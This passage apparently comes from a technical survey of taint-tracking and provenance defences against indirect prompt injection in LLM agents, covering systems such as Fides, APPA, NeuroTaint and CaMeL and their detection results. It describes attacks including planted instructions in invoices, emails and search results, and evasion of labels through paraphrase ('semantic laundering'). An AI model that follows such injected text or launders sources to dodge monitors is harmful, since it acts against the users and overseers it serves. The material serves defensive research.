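Fides labels the planner's context as a whole. After the planner opens the invoice, "The user wants this paid today" gets the same untrusted label as "I need to email the statement", although the user did ask for the payment. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that further reading cannot restore a lost permission in a system like this, because adding trusted text to an untrusted context leaves it untrusted. An agent that works all day could lose its most useful permissions when it opens its first web page. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes session-level taint as sound but unusable for this reason.

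Taint that lasts for a session is more practical when it restricts very little. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, a system that tracks secrets inside the operating system. If a tool reads a secret file, the taint passes to the agent that receives the output and to every command the agent later starts. This covers a secret that the model has copied into a new command, without comparing any words. The agent can keep working, but a tainted program may send data only to destinations derived from the user's intent.

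A developer could instead exempt text that the model has put into its own words, but then rewording removes the label. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls this semantic laundering and defines it as

$$\mathcal{T}(\phi(t)) \subset \mathcal{T}(t)$$

where $\mathcal{T}(t)$ is the set of labels on a text $t$, and $\phi$ is a summary, paraphrase or translation. In its example, a sentence about fixing a critical bug in "Project Titan authentication" becomes, after two rewrites, "Improved login security". A tracker that looks for the project's name would find nothing left to label.

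In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), an attacker passed false information through a tool that the agent trusted. The attack succeeded every time when the information took on the tool's trust level, and never when it kept the label of its original source. The study didn't build a way to preserve that label, so the second result shows only what accurate labels would achieve. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the source can be lost even without a compromised tool. When a memory system condenses outside text into a memory, it can make the text look like the user's own history or a confirmed procedure.

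A compromise is to label each thought by the passages it draws on. *AgentKernel* does this for memories, but acknowledges that an attacker can write text that blurs which passage supports which memory, making the label too lenient. Costa and colleagues describe a safer version by Siddiqui and colleagues. It looks for a subset of the messages that is enough to produce a similar answer, then has the model write the answer again from that subset alone. The new answer can have a more trusted label because the model didn't see the other messages when writing it.

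A model's own report of which source it used can't safely remove a taint label, though asking the model would be simpler. In the banking run that Jia and colleagues replayed, the model mistook the planted instruction for a note from the user, so relying on its report would have cleared the attack. *SafeFlow* (2026) allows a model's explanation to supply evidence but not to remove a taint label.

APPA confines the reading of untrusted text to a temporary branch of the agent. The branch starts with a copy of the agent's context, reads the text and loses permissions. It then returns only an answer from a fixed set. The main agent keeps its context and permissions. In tests that included simulated office work, agents completed 64% to 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Kravchenko and colleagues note that a hijacked branch can still return a false answer from the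 permitted set.

Confinement works when later steps need only a small answer, such as whether an invoice is overdue. It helps much less when the agent has to reason at length about the untrusted text, such as when it compares ten web pages to decide what to look up next. Then either the planner has to read the text and lose permissions, or a person has to vouch for the text. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory, takes the strictest approach by showing the planner only a meaningless reference to an untrusted text until a person has viewed and accepted the exact text.

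### NeuroTaint: reconstructing the flow afterwards

If the software doesn't have to decide permissions during a run, it can look for actual influence instead of assuming that untrusted text influenced every thought. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that does this using the complete log of a finished run. For each sensitive tool call, it looks for untrusted sources that influenced the call.

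NeuroTaint builds a graph of the run, in which each tool call is a node and labels pass along the connections. When the agent saves something to memory, the label goes with it, and NeuroTaint restores the label when the agent retrieves the entry, even days later in another session.

NeuroTaint then compares each source with the arguments of the call, using four tests ordered from least to most computation. The first checks for a unique marker that NeuroTaint added to the source. The second measures the longest sequence of characters that both texts contain in the same order, as a share of the shorter text, and reports a flow at 15% or more. The third converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares those, which can catch a paraphrase. The fourth repeats this comparison on small chunks of the source, in case a long page contains one hostile paragraph.

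A source can also change what the agent does without any of its words appearing in the call. In one example from the paper, a poisoned search result makes an agent send its findings to an outside server instead of running code as it normally would. If the text comparisons find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text in the agent's history and prompts another model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call.

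Restatements could make this last test give the wrong result. In the published prompt, the altered history differs from the original only in the source, so a restatement such as "I need to send the results to the server" would apparently stay in it. The judging model might then conclude that the agent would have made the call anyway. Defences that measure influence by removing one span at a time have the same weakness.

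Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, outside content was meant to reach or influence a sensitive call.

| Evidence needed to detect the flow | Scenarios | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 15 |
| Partly copied text | 45 | 45 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| Small passage in a long document | 15 | 15 |
| Effect on the decision | 40 | 37 |

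NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios. Seven of the 13 flows it missed involved repeated paraphrasing, so paraphrasing can occasionally hide a flow even from a tracker designed to detect it.

NeuroTaint's false alarm figure may be too low. For ordinary comparisons of meaning, it reported a flow once similarity reached 0.60, but the policies for safe control scenarios apparently required 0.95. An auditor in real use wouldn't know in advance which runs were safe, and so couldn't apply the higher threshold only to those.

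As a detector on the same scenarios, Fides found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms, which is close to guessing. This is weak evidence about how well it protects an agent, because Fides is built to block risky calls that untrusted text could have influenced, whether or not it did. Fides also raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and looks more like a problem with the test setup than with the labels.

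NeuroTaint audits flows rather than blocking them, mainly because a flow isn't necessarily an attack. It should report that the invoice influenced the payment of 240, even though that is what the user wanted. Cai and colleagues leave it to a person or another model to judge whether a reported flow is harmful. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, all 16 false alarms disappeared, but the number of flows caught fell from 187 to 179.

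Blocking would also stop harmless runs whenever the audit raised a false alarm. If one run in 1,000 contained a harmful flow, a false alarm rate of 8% would stop about 80 harmless runs for each harmful one. The rate might be lower in ordinary use, since most of the false alarms came from deliberately difficult controls. Speed seems a smaller obstacle, because an audit adds only about a quarter of a second on average.

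### What the guarantees leave uncovered

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey ways of recording how an agent reached a result. They class CaMeL and Fides as systems that act on individual tool-call arguments during a run, and NeuroTaint as one that works afterwards. They also sort records by whether software logged a connection directly, someone inferred it later, or the agent declared it. Anything read from a reasoning trace is only declared, which they consider the weakest kind, so a line such as "the page says to add mustard" shows only what the agent claims its source was.

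CaMeL and Fides don't rely on such claims, and they can protect an agent's actions whether or not restating an instruction increases its influence. If the planner never reads the invoice, it can't confuse the invoice's text with its own thoughts or continue in line with a copy of it. The quarantined model lacks this protection because it is an ordinary language model reasoning over hostile text. If restating an instruction increases its influence on that model, the effect will show up in the value or summary the model returns.

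In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, but one of the emails contains an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The agent then sends an empty summary to the right person, and the policy allows it. A policy that also required message content to be trusted would prevent this, but it would stop the agent from sending any summary of untrusted email. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against Fides with the checks on. Costa and colleagues discounted all three under categories that include attacks that alter a text without changing the agent's course of action.

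The guarantees also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so they don't cover hostile tool descriptions like those in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Outside data can also influence whether the agent takes a step, even if the step itself contains none of that data. *SPA* (2026) handles this by giving each step the label of whatever caused it to run. If the agent makes a payment only because an invoice is marked overdue, the payment gets the invoice's label.

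A misleading summary is harder to catch, because models often overlook the quality of a source even when the context shows it. *LaunderBench* (2026) gave models five pages about an invented claim that had only a weak source. GPT-4.1 presented the claim as established in 62% of 100 scenarios, and GPT-4o-mini in 96%. Stating the type of source eliminated the problem in every model tested this way, while a diagram of which page cited which barely helped GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL and Fides already record the sources of every value, so their software could show readers a summary's sources even when no rule requires it to block the message.
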